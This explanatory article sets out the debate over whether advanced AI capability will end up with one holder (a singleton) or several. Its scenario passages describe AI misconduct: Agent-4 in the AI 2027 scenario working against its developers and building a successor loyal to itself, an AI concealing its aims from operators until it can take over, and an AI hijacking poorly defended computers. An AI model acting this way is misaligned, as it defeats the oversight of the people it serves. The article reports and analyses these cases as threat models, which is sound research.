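# Singleton and multipolar AI takeoff: whether capability gathers in one holder and how it spreads

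## What a singleton takeoff is and what it assumes

A singleton takeoff is a forecast that one very advanced AI system, or the company or state that controls it, will pull so far ahead during a period of fast progress that nobody can restrain it afterwards. The rival forecast is that several AI systems, companies or states will remain competitive. Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced it in a paper, *What is a Singleton?* (2005), and extended it in a book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

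### Takeoff, singleton and multipolar outcome

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. For Bostrom, it begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has access to books and computers, and ends when a machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. In his terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Along the way, the system may pass what he calls the crossover, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which do the same in turn. The generation time is how long one pass through the loop takes. It is short if changing code is enough to produce a better system, and much longer if the next system requires a new chip factory.

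In set theory, a singleton is a set with one member. Bostrom uses the word for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a machine, but it could also be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or even a moral code. Suppose a code requires its followers to favour one another, and they can monitor who complies. Once enough agents have adopted it, the rest have a selfish reason to join, and the code may become universal. If it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, Bostrom counts it as a singleton, although nobody in particular is in charge. All these kinds of singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race.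 A singleton can also contain any number of agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal state does.

In a multipolar outcome, several holders of advanced AI persist and none can overrule the rest. A holder is whoever commands a body of AI capability. It can be an AI system, a company, a state or a coalition, so it need not be a single mind. Bostrom gives the example of the atomic bomb. About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators, but the holder of the bomb was the United States government, which answered to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. Similarly, a company that runs a million copies of a model is one holder as long as the copies do what the company wants.

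Either politics or technical limits can keep one holder from dominating. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, the computational biologist Koichi Takahashi (2018) uses "multipolar" only for worlds where a singleton is technically possible but treaties or politics prevent it. He calls a world of interdependent agents an "ecosystem" if technical limits keep any of them from becoming dominant. Both are multipolar in the broader sense that no holder can overrule the rest, but only the first depends on arrangements that can lapse.

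### How fast, how many, and who

Arguments about takeoff often conflate the questions of how fast it is, how many holders it leaves, and whether the holder is an AI or people. Speed gets most of the attention. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, sorts the disagreements among forecasters into three cruxes, two of which concern speed.

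The speed of a takeoff affects how many holders there are but does not determine the number. Bostrom argues that in a fast takeoff the leader may finish before anyone else has started. But if every laboratory received every improvement the day it was discovered, AI could go from human level to superintelligence in a week without reducing the number of holders. A slow takeoff could end in a singleton if states spent thirty years negotiating one. Bostrom also describes a multipolar world that later becomes a singleton, when a second technological leap gives one of the surviving powers a decisive lead.

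The number of holders doesn't determine who they are. A singleton could be a government whose machines obey it, and a multipolar world could consist of AI systems that answer to nobody. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explicitly separates the two questions. The danger it describes is that humans permanently lose power, whether to one system or to many that compete and bargain among themselves.

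The number of holders still matters a great deal. With a single AI on top there is one chance to get its values right, because a superintelligence with bad values would, as Bostrom warns, stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences. Human singletons carry a similar risk. Today other states can overtake a badly run country, invade it or take in its emigrants, but Bostrom notes that none of these remedies would work against a bad singleton. Several holders give several chances, but competition can push each of them to move before its systems are safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading and a lagging state that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The gap between them, and how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of the prize, can make pausing rational for both or make racing the only stable outcome. *Paths to singleton*,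 an essay that sorts takeoff arguments by their premises, suggests that the AI's values may be the only problem worth solving if a singleton is coming, while institutions that keep cooperation worthwhile may matter more if it is not.

### The four assumptions

The singleton forecast comes apart into four assumptions:

1. Intelligence accumulates in one agent.
2. Gains pass to that agent's successors faster than they reach its rivals.
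3. The computing environment is neutral.
4. The leader can turn the resulting lead into control.

The forecast requires all four assumptions, so it is less likely than any one of them alone. Someone who is 80% confident in each assumption, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% confident in the whole chain (0.8⁴). That figure covers only this route to a singleton, so someone can consistently reject the chain and still expect a singleton. A world government founded by treaty, for example, needs none of the four assumptions. Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, partly because human societies have been merging into larger units since hunter-gatherer bands.

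A singleton takeoff assumes, first, that the skills that matter, such as research, planning, persuasion and hacking, accumulate in one system with one set of goals, so that an improvement anywhere strengthens the whole. This would be false if capability were spread over many specialised systems that depend on one another, as a city's skills are spread over its residents. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the picture of a "single, titanic mind" almost certainly wrong and expect the growth of machine intelligence to be plural, social and entangled with people. Distance is also a physical obstacle. Takahashi points out that the distance between an agent's main computing parts limits how fast it can respond as a whole. Light needs about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, and in that time an ordinary processor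 gets through some 200 million cycles. A mind spread over several continents therefore has to wait for signals to travel between its parts or let the parts act on their own.

If this assumption alone fails, a singleton is still quite possible. A group of systems then holds the lead, and one company or state may command the group. But the group's position is less secure than a single agent's. Bostrom observes that a human group that seizes power has to fear being overthrown by a smaller clique of insiders, while a single unified agent does not. A group of AI systems might face the same threat, unless they share the same goals so completely that they behave as one.

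The assumption about successors and rivals is that a gain in capability reaches a system's successors faster than it reaches rivals. Developers build later systems from the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), outputs or code of earlier ones, forming lineages in which each system can inherit its predecessors' gains. Rivals can get the same gains by reading published research, hiring the developer's engineers, stealing the weights or using distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. How quickly they do so depends largely on how developers make their money. According to *Paths to singleton*, developers who sell their algorithms as soon as they have them push the world towards a multipolar outcome, while those who hoard them could push it towards a singleton. Renting out a hoarded AI weakens this effect, because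 a rival with enough money can use it to build its own.

If this assumption alone fails, the followers stay close and the outcome is multipolar, however quick the takeoff. How close they are can be measured in time or in capability. A clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader stands now. A capability lead is how much more capable the leader is at the same moment. If capability doubles every d months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable. A six-month lead therefore makes the leader twice as capable if capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. This means leaks have to arrive in time, not just eventually. Takahashi assumes that technology always spreads in the end and that imbalances of power even out, but still allows that a lucky leader could make its advantage permanent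 before the others catch up.

The computing environment consists of the chips, networks, software, other programs and owners among which an AI system runs; some authors call it the computational medium. "Neutral" can mean three things here:

- It can mean passive: the environment does not react to what anyone does in it. A mountain gets no steeper because the climber has trained, whereas the other players at a poker table change their game once somebody keeps winning.
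- It can mean impartial, like a toll road that charges every lorry the same. A football ground full of home supporters is not impartial.
- It can mean uncontested, in that nobody else is after the same space. A driveway is usually uncontested, and a parking space in the city centre at noon is not.

These properties can occur separately. A toll road at rush hour, for example, is impartial but fiercely contested. Computing hardware could lack all three. Bostrom himself expects chips to become more expensive as digital minds take up more of the installed capacity, which is a reaction to those minds. A cloud company that owns part of one AI developer may serve that developer first. The machines may also already be full of other programs, including replicators, which copy themselves, so variants that copy better become more common. On passivity, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be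 Cooperative* (2026) argues that when a system enters a world of other adaptive agents, they adjust to it, and the conditions its developers trained it for no longer hold.

If only the neutrality assumption fails, the lead may widen or narrow, depending on whether the environment favours the leader or the followers. Where others react or compete for the same machines, each gain in intelligence produces less growth than the last, and some of the gain goes into defence. In all these cases, being the most capable no longer implies growing the fastest. A singleton may still form, but its holder may be whoever owned the chips rather than whoever was most capable.

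The remaining assumption is that a lead can become control. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination, whether or not it tries. Takahashi sets a stricter test, under which the leader must have an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. He doubts that a modest edge in intelligence would pass this test, because the computation needed to predict what many rivals will do can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Extra computing power then adds little foresight. If each further variable doubles the work, a holder with a thousand times its rival's computing power can take about ten more variables into account, which is an advantage but seems unlikely to be enough for world domination.

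Having a decisive advantage also doesn't mean using it to form a singleton. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage. In 1946 it offered to hand its monopoly to an international agency. Stalin refused, and no singleton formed.

If only the step to control fails, one holder is far ahead of all the others but cannot get rid of them. The outcome would be multipolar and could still be extremely unequal, with one holder having most of the world's computing power and the others just enough to make attacking them not worthwhile. How large a lead a holder would need to get rid of the others depends on whether attack or defence takes fewer resources.

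## The case that one holder pulls ahead

The oldest version of the argument doesn't involve rivals. It comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

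This argument already uses two of the four assumptions: that all the skill of machine design is in one machine, and that each machine's gains go to its successor. But the argument would still hold if ten laboratories ran the loop side by side at the same pace, and then there would be no singleton. The case for a single winner also needs a reason why the loop would run in only one place.

### A loop inside one project

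Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a single project would pull ahead in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which the institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He predicted that the project's AI would go from modest ability to far surpassing everything else within weeks or hours. Most critics objected to the speed, but Hanson objected to the idea that a single project would do it, arguing that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community.

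Yudkowsky gives the example of a programmer who asks an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary programming task for the AI, except that its own memory uses the old method. It can switch to the new one and become slightly better at every later task, including the next improvement. Humans have never been able to do this, since science and writing gave people better knowledge without changing the brain's circuitry.

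Such a loop can easily stall. A compiler that optimises its own code speeds up once, then stops improving. Eurisko, an early AI program that rewrote its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stalled. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear reactor, in which the reaction dies away if each neutron releases 0.9994 new ones on average and grows if it releases 1.0006. He thought an AI would probably either stall or improve explosively, because steady progress at a human pace would require returns that diminish at exactly the right rate.

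More hardware could carry a stalled AI over the threshold. The AI might rent it, or take over badly defended computers on the internet. Its code would be no better at first, but each improvement would now apply to, say, ten thousand times as much computing power and so lead to more improvements. This assumes that cloud companies would rent to the AI as they would to anyone else, that the owners of the hijacked machines wouldn't react, and that no other program had already taken the hardware.

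Yudkowsky argues that rivals don't get the same improvements because AIs of different design can't easily trade what they know. Even two AIs running identical code would form separate internal concepts of an apple if each saw one for the first time, and they would need a common language to exchange what they had learned. Different designs make this much harder. In 2008 AI programmers shared data, but hardly anyone bought ready-made knowledge and added it to a new system. Code changes are also hard to share, because a modification that suits one system's internals is of little use to a system built differently. General insights are easier to pass on, but the recipient has to understand AI theory to apply them. Yudkowsky expected the explosion to begin at about the point where an AI could do that.

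This last step leaves out human engineers, who already understand AI theory, change jobs, and can rebuild an idea for a different system. Until AI does most of the research, they can carry insights between projects whether or not the AIs can communicate.

In a later report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked why the leading economy doesn't keep pulling further ahead if knowledge helps produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. By contrast, early humans and chimpanzees exchanged no useful genes, so chimpanzees never caught up.

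AI would follow the second pattern in its most extreme form only if there were few leading projects and they kept their research secret and built incompatible systems. One of them would also have to find a basic improvement that the others lacked, and its AI would have to stay a single agent with coherent goals as it spread over more hardware. If capability then rose steeply towards the end, a seven-day lead could be enough for the AI to shut down or confine its competitors. The scenario therefore assumes that intelligence accumulates in one agent and that a lead can become control.

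Yudkowsky didn't think all these conditions had to hold. He argued that if the returns on self-improvement are high enough, the leader takes everything almost regardless of the other conditions. In his deliberately absurd example, a simple trick produces superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, and the runner-up is very unlikely to find the same trick in that time. His evidence for high returns comes mainly from evolution. The human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same anatomy, which suggests that small changes in design can produce large gains in ability. This is stronger evidence about what natural selection found on the way to humans than about what an AI would find beyond them.

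The argument from incompatible designs has held up less well, so the case for a single winner now depends more on speed and secrecy. By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved towards Hanson's view on this point, partly because open-source chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared algorithms. Since then most leading developers have settled on one broad type of neural network, the transformer, and train it on much the same public text.

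### The lead compared with the length of the takeoff

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* doesn't need incompatible designs. He compares the usual gap between competing projects with the length of the takeoff. For six technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important, he estimates how far the second was behind the first:

| Technology | Approximate gap in months |
|---|---|
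| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 |

A takeoff lasting a few days is shorter than even the shortest of these gaps, while one lasting decades is longer than all of them, so several projects would go through it together. If takeoff lasts somewhere between the two, two projects may well be in it at the same time, but Bostrom argues that one of them can still win. Suppose takeoff lasts a year. The AI takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover, where its own work becomes the main driver of its improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If the leader starts six months before its closest rival, it finishes when the rival is still three months short of the crossover.

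In this example, the outcome depends on how the lead compares with the final three months. If the lead were two months, the rival would be a month past the crossover when the leader finished, and its own AI would already be driving its progress. So a takeoff that is slow overall can still produce one winner if its last phase is short. Several projects can win even in a fairly fast takeoff if they are close enough together.

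The example also assumes that none of the leader's gains spread to others during the year. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on this chapter, the researcher Katja Grace pointed out that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that others are also improving quickly at that stage. The leader's private loop makes a big difference only later.

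Bostrom accepts that imitation usually helps followers, but he argues that this help can fade as the gap widens, much as a cyclist who drops too far behind the leader loses shelter from the wind. A project that is far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries because they depend on machines or methods it doesn't have. A big enough lead might also allow the leader to sabotage its rivals or stop leaks.

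An AI frontrunner might leak fewer secrets than a human one. Human organisations become less efficient as they grow, partly because their members have their own interests. Those members can also take bribes or leave for a competitor. The parts of an AI system need not have separate interests. This advantage depends on intelligence accumulating in one agent, and it arrives late, because the project's secrets depend on people's loyalty for as long as people run it.

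### A company that automates its own research

The current version of the argument replaces the self-rewriting mind with a company that uses its AI systems to do AI research, builds better systems with the results, and keeps the best for itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies the idea to states in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give a decisive economic and military advantage and warns that China is still in the race.

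To pull ahead, one company would seemingly have to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky thinks this is less difficult than it sounds, because very little of humanity's brainpower goes into AI research. Most people aren't scientists, and scientists spend years in education, each have to learn what others already know, and communicate slowly through speech. A well-funded project might be able to buy as much effective thinking about AI as the whole human field provides.

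Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that the project that keeps the most discoveries private is ahead even if it makes only a small share of the total, because every project can use all the public discoveries plus its own private ones. Suppose there are ten projects. The leader makes 12 discoveries a month, the others make 10 each, and everyone publishes half. Each month 51 discoveries become public, so the leader can use 57 and each follower 56, although the leader makes only about 12% of all discoveries.

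On these numbers, secrecy alone produces only a small lead. The leader is less than 2% ahead, and would be only 20% ahead if nobody published anything. Kokotajlo adds that discoveries also speed up further discovery, which would make the gap grow much faster, so his argument depends on this self-improvement loop as well as on secrecy.

He expected the leading companies to "go quiet" as progress sped up and to live on money from investors, parent companies or governments while their private discoveries piled up. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario that shows how this might happen. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a series of AI agents to do AI research. Its American competitors are three to nine months behind, and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is at first behind by a similar margin.

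In the scenario, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of progress, and OpenBrain decides not to release it. Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights a month later. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times human speed. This only quadruples the pace of progress, because there aren't enough chips for all the experiments the copies could run. OpenBrain later sells a smaller version and keeps the full one. By September it has Agent-4, which makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

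DeepCent is then about two months behind. At Agent-4's pace, that lead is worth more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress, though two months would be a narrow lead in Bostrom's example. The scenario splits when researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. In one ending, a committee of company and government officials continues because China is so close. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and humanity loses control. In the other, the committee slows down, replaces Agent-4 with systems people can monitor, and stays in charge.

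AI 2027 relies on the same assumptions as the older arguments but relaxes some of them. Capability gathers in one company, in hundreds of thousands of AI copies that divide the work and act together because they have the same origin and much the same goals. The assumption that gains reach successors faster than rivals still holds after DeepCent steals Agent-2, because OpenBrain has built something better by the time DeepCent can use it. The two governments decide who gets chips and electricity, so the computing environment is not neutral. In the ending where humanity loses control, the American and Chinese systems strike a bargain and build a common successor, rather than one system simply defeating the rest.

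The scenario is an illustration, and its exact dates and multipliers are guesses. It mainly shows that one holder could pull ahead without a sudden insight. Ordinary employees, data centres and security failures are enough, provided that automated research speeds up progress as much as it does in the scenario.

### Why no past technology gave one power the world

Kokotajlo argues that a large enough lead in technology could let one power win, even though steam engines, aircraft and nuclear weapons all spread to several powers. In his view, nobody ever got far enough ahead. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. If he is right, a lead of about thirty years would have been enough to conquer the world at several points in the last three centuries.

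Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo argues that secrets are easier to keep in an AI project than in a national economy. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, while leaks speed up only a little, the thirty-year lead shrinks to between about four months and three years. He put the chance of one project getting such a lead under those conditions at 30% or more.

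His own illustration only partly supports this. In it, the leader's advantage narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress. But six months at 10 to 100 times the speed is only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast to match a thirty-year lead. Also, the fleets in his comparison already existed, whereas a company six months ahead in software may still need years to build factories and weapons. The comparison works only if AI speeds up construction as well as research.

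Members of the *Superintelligence 7* reading group suggested the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas as a closer precedent. Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that European diseases and large numbers of local rebels accounted for much of this success. Kokotajlo answered in the same discussion that an AI could also recruit human factions and play them off against each other. This is a fair reply, and it means that a small group doesn't have to overpower everyone by itself. But Spain didn't take over the whole world, because Portugal, England and France had similar ships and guns and took colonies of their own. The conquest shows that a large lead can let a small group defeat people who are far behind, but also that close rivals can limit the winner.

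### Whether the frontrunner would want control

A holder that could take over might choose not to. Bostrom recounts that during the American nuclear monopoly, Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union. The United States did neither. It is unclear how much restraint this took. One member of the reading group doubted that a few atomic bombs would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

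Bostrom thinks several things that restrain human organisations might not restrain an AI. One is attitude to risk. A state won't stake all its territory on a 10% chance of becoming ten times as large. An AI that valued each extra square kilometre equally would be indifferent to that bet and would take it at 11%. People also follow moral rules, or settle for an outcome that is good enough, and an AI might do neither. Revolutions often disappoint the people who start them, which makes others hesitate, but a superintelligence might foresee the results more clearly. It would also be a single agent, so it would have no fellow conspirators to fear.

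The remaining restraint is the harm conquest would do. Conquest by nuclear war would have been appalling even for the winner, but a holder with a much larger technological lead might disarm all other countries without killing anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily.

Some of these restraints are easier to remove than others. Greater capability makes a takeover easier and its results more predictable for any holder, including a human government. Appetite for risk and respect for rules, however, depend on what the holder values. Bostrom argues only that an AI need not share human attitudes toward risk and rules, which is much weaker than showing that it won't. An AI that learns from human writing and feedback might acquire some of these attitudes. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) adds that controlling the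 world may not be the best way for an AI with several different objectives to meet them.

Restraint might also lead to a singleton. Kokotajlo suggests that a human project with an obedient AI might refuse to take over the world and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. A body that could enforce such a ban against every state would itself be close to a singleton. If the leader leaves other projects alone, they keep developing their own systems, and a less restrained rival may later gain a decisive advantage. Restraint alone would keep the outcome multipolar only if every holder that gained such an advantage declined to use it.

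## The case that many holders keep pace

People who expect a multipolar takeoff mostly think that no holder will get far enough ahead to dominate the others, rather than that a leader would show restraint. Robin Hanson argues that discoveries are too small and spread too easily for one project to outgrow the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects that before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful system, other people will already be using a slightly worse one. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI can improve AI without capability gathering in one agent.

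The case that many holders keep pace doesn't require slow progress. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson said that past trends gave reason to watch for a shift to a world economy growing 100 to 1,000 times as fast. The shift would come sometime in the next century and take several years. He mainly objected to the idea that one project would achieve this growth by itself.

### Many small discoveries

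Hanson tested that idea on an imaginary company called UberTool. The company finds a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the best versions to itself and uses them to make better ones. It plans to stay closed until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could form a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals their first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Engelbart understood what these tools would look like long before others did, yet having them didn't make his team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that a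 glimpse of modern software would have helped much. He thinks the team lacked a large community of builders and users adding thousands of small improvements.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because a better mouse, unlike a better AI, does very little to improve the mind that designs the next one. An AI project might also avoid Engelbart's problem if it needed only a few deep insights. Hanson distinguishes a system's architecture (its overall design) from its content (the many small pieces of knowledge and skill inside it). If developers follow common standards and their systems improve mainly by adding content, the whole industry can grow very quickly while no project gets far ahead. Architecture could produce a single winner only through a long run of powerful insights, each making the system just effective enough to find the next. Twenty insights that each doubled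 effectiveness would multiply it by about a million (2²⁰), and Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough. The AI research he had seen mostly rearranged a few old designs.

The record since then is mixed. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an online exchange about takeoff, Yudkowsky said that the broad abilities of GPT-3, an early large language model, had refuted Hanson's expectation of specialised systems. He seems right about that, but several companies have since built general models of similar ability, so generality hasn't yet given one of them the huge private lead that Yudkowsky predicted.

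According to Hanson, the best competitor beats the others by a wide margin when resources are unequal, earlier wins make later ones easier, or quality depends on a few crucial choices. The gap is narrower when information leaks, competitors share standards, or they buy inputs from one another. Early life seems to have been an extreme case of inequality, since one form eliminated every trace of the others. The gains from farming and industry were much less concentrated, which Hanson attributes mainly to information leaking more easily. His forecast is therefore conditional, and a company that publishes nothing and makes its own chips would weaken two of the forces that he expects to keep rivals close.

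Whether one group pulls ahead also depends on when breakthroughs come. Hanson's forecasts are mostly about brain emulations, which are computer models of particular people's brains that can work as those people would. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a competitive economy of such workers. If the scanning and modelling techniques are ready while computers are still expensive, emulations replace human workers gradually as computers get cheaper. But if one group makes the last modelling breakthrough when running an emulation costs far less than a human wage, it could suddenly become enormously rich. The same could happen with AI if someone found a missing idea after the world had built the hardware to exploit it.

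Hanson warned that a "total tech war" can be self-fulfilling, because a group that expects its rivals to seek total victory has to stop sharing and seek it too. In reply, Yudkowsky distinguished three possible technological landscapes. In the smoothest, nobody can take everything even if nobody shares. In a steeper one, a leader who doesn't share pulls away through compound growth, while sharing keeps everyone close. In the steepest, one further discovery gives its owner the option of taking over, however much the competitors shared before. He thought expectations could be self-fulfilling only in the middle case, and that AI belonged in the steepest. Hanson replied that this would make AI unlike any technology in history, and that Yudkowsky hadn't yet given a good enough argument for it.

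### A slightly worse system comes first

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson, but still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with 3–4% recently. Even the takeoff that Christiano calls slow would be faster than any economic growth the world has known.

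Christiano starts from the claim that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first. Unlike Hanson's argument, this doesn't require progress to come from thousands of small insights. Christiano adds that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would have almost as large an effect. Suppose a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, it would have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and earn six months of enormous profits. Someone could also have bought a large military advantage earlier and used it against the project. He concludes that by the time the project's AI arrives, the world will be full of systems that are nearly as good, so it won't have an overwhelming advantage.

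Recursive self-improvement is compatible with many holders keeping pace. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's exchange, Christiano imagines AI that doubles the speed of the whole field's research, then doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals started at a year and kept halving, they would add up to only two years (12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months), so progress could become explosive without any sudden jump. He denies that the loop would begin at full speed. AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. Its capability might then double in a year, and he sees no reason why it should suddenly double in ten seconds. If one system could improve explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and the earlier system's owner would have started the takeoff first.

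This allows for a single agent with a powerful self-improvement loop, but not for a period in which only one holder has anything like that agent. A gradual takeoff could still produce a singleton if one company made all the intermediate systems, so Christiano's argument also depends on competition. He expected annual spending on AI and hardware research to reach trillions of dollars, and he thought it would be hard to jump ahead of an industry that had already found most of the easy improvements. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from a total of $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

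History gives some reason to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) won't arrive in one leap. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Large jumps are extremely rare across technologies, and AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AI is more prone to them, though it considers the question open. Their rarity would be good evidence about an ordinary technology, but it is weaker evidence about AGI because AGI might be able to improve itself, which is disputed.

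### Sudden jumps and unused prototypes

Yudkowsky's main reply is that an invention can develop gradually and still have sudden effects. An almost critical nuclear pile existed before the first critical one in Chicago, but only by about an hour. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, added only a little to existing AI methods but still broke the trend in computer Go.

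Totals such as world output can fail to show jumps like these. A small project's work hardly affects the world economy until it succeeds, and Yudkowsky expected output to stay near its trend until an AI abruptly ended the world. In that case, measuring takeoff by economic growth would give no warning.

He also argued that the slightly worse system might exist without anyone using it. Researchers could design a Covid vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it took far longer, so a system that designed vaccines in an hour would have changed little. He thought regulation would also hold back AI-built houses and self-driving cars. An AI might also hold back by choice. If it could conceal only 95% of what its actions meant, it would expect its operators to catch it and would do nothing suspicious. A slightly better system that could conceal everything might act at once, and people would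 then see a harmless product followed by a takeover.

Yudkowsky also answered the argument from heavy investment by saying that a field can attract a lot of money without any of it funding the approach that turns out to matter. The world spent far more on transport than the Wright brothers spent on flight, and companies were investing billions in better software while a team of about fifteen people at DeepMind built AlphaGo. The system that ends the multipolar period could likewise be a strange prototype from outside the mainstream of a trillion-dollar industry.

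Christiano thought AlphaGo showed the opposite. Computer Go had mostly been the work of individual programmers, he argued, so a large laboratory could make quick gains just by entering the field. No laboratory could do the same in an industry that had already spent trillions. He added that if prototypes often went from useless to world-changing, there should also be products that went from nothing to $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky answered that bureaucracy would prevent this. Christiano doubted that every government would block improvements to factories, solar panels, chips and mining equipment.

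The exchange narrowed the disagreement in one respect. Christiano said that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research for a long time, and then one day began to. His prediction of a gradual takeoff therefore depends on people using AI in research about as soon as it becomes useful. If regulation or caution delays that for years, the first systems used to speed up AI research could be much more powerful.

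Christiano also answered Yudkowsky's argument from the gap between chimpanzees and humans. He said that AI developers look for usefulness at every stage and so would find partial versions of human abilities early, whereas natural selection didn't optimize chimpanzees for usefulness. That is a good reason to expect a smoother path than evolution took, but it doesn't show that partial versions of every important ability exist.

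Christiano and Yudkowsky made few predictions that could settle their disagreement. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, would earn under $10 million a year and that its revenue would then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Coding assistants have since come into wide use and earn far more than Christiano guessed. Their spread before any superintelligence fits Christiano's general picture, but it hardly counts against Yudkowsky, because he had allowed for that possibility.

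The chip designer Nvidia fits Christiano's view less well. He expected competitors to erode its roughly tenfold markup and its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia's profits and share price rose enormously over the following years. Evidently, a company can keep a large lead even when rivals are investing heavily. But Nvidia sells to many competing AI developers, so its lead in chips has not given any one of them control of AI.

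### Improvement without a single agent

Drexler disputes the assumption that advanced AI has to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a limited job and pass on the result. AI research is a set of such jobs. One system can collect training data while another proposes designs and others train and test them. As each gets better at its job, the collection produces better systems, including better ones for AI research. This is recursive improvement, although no system rewrites itself or pursues a goal beyond its current task.

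On this view, the collection of services as a whole has general intelligence, because it can produce a new service for almost any task. Drexler argues that people don't need a single agent with broad, long-term goals to get the benefits of superintelligence, though he doesn't deny that they could build one. He expects that people with a rich set of services could use them to contain such an agent if it appeared.

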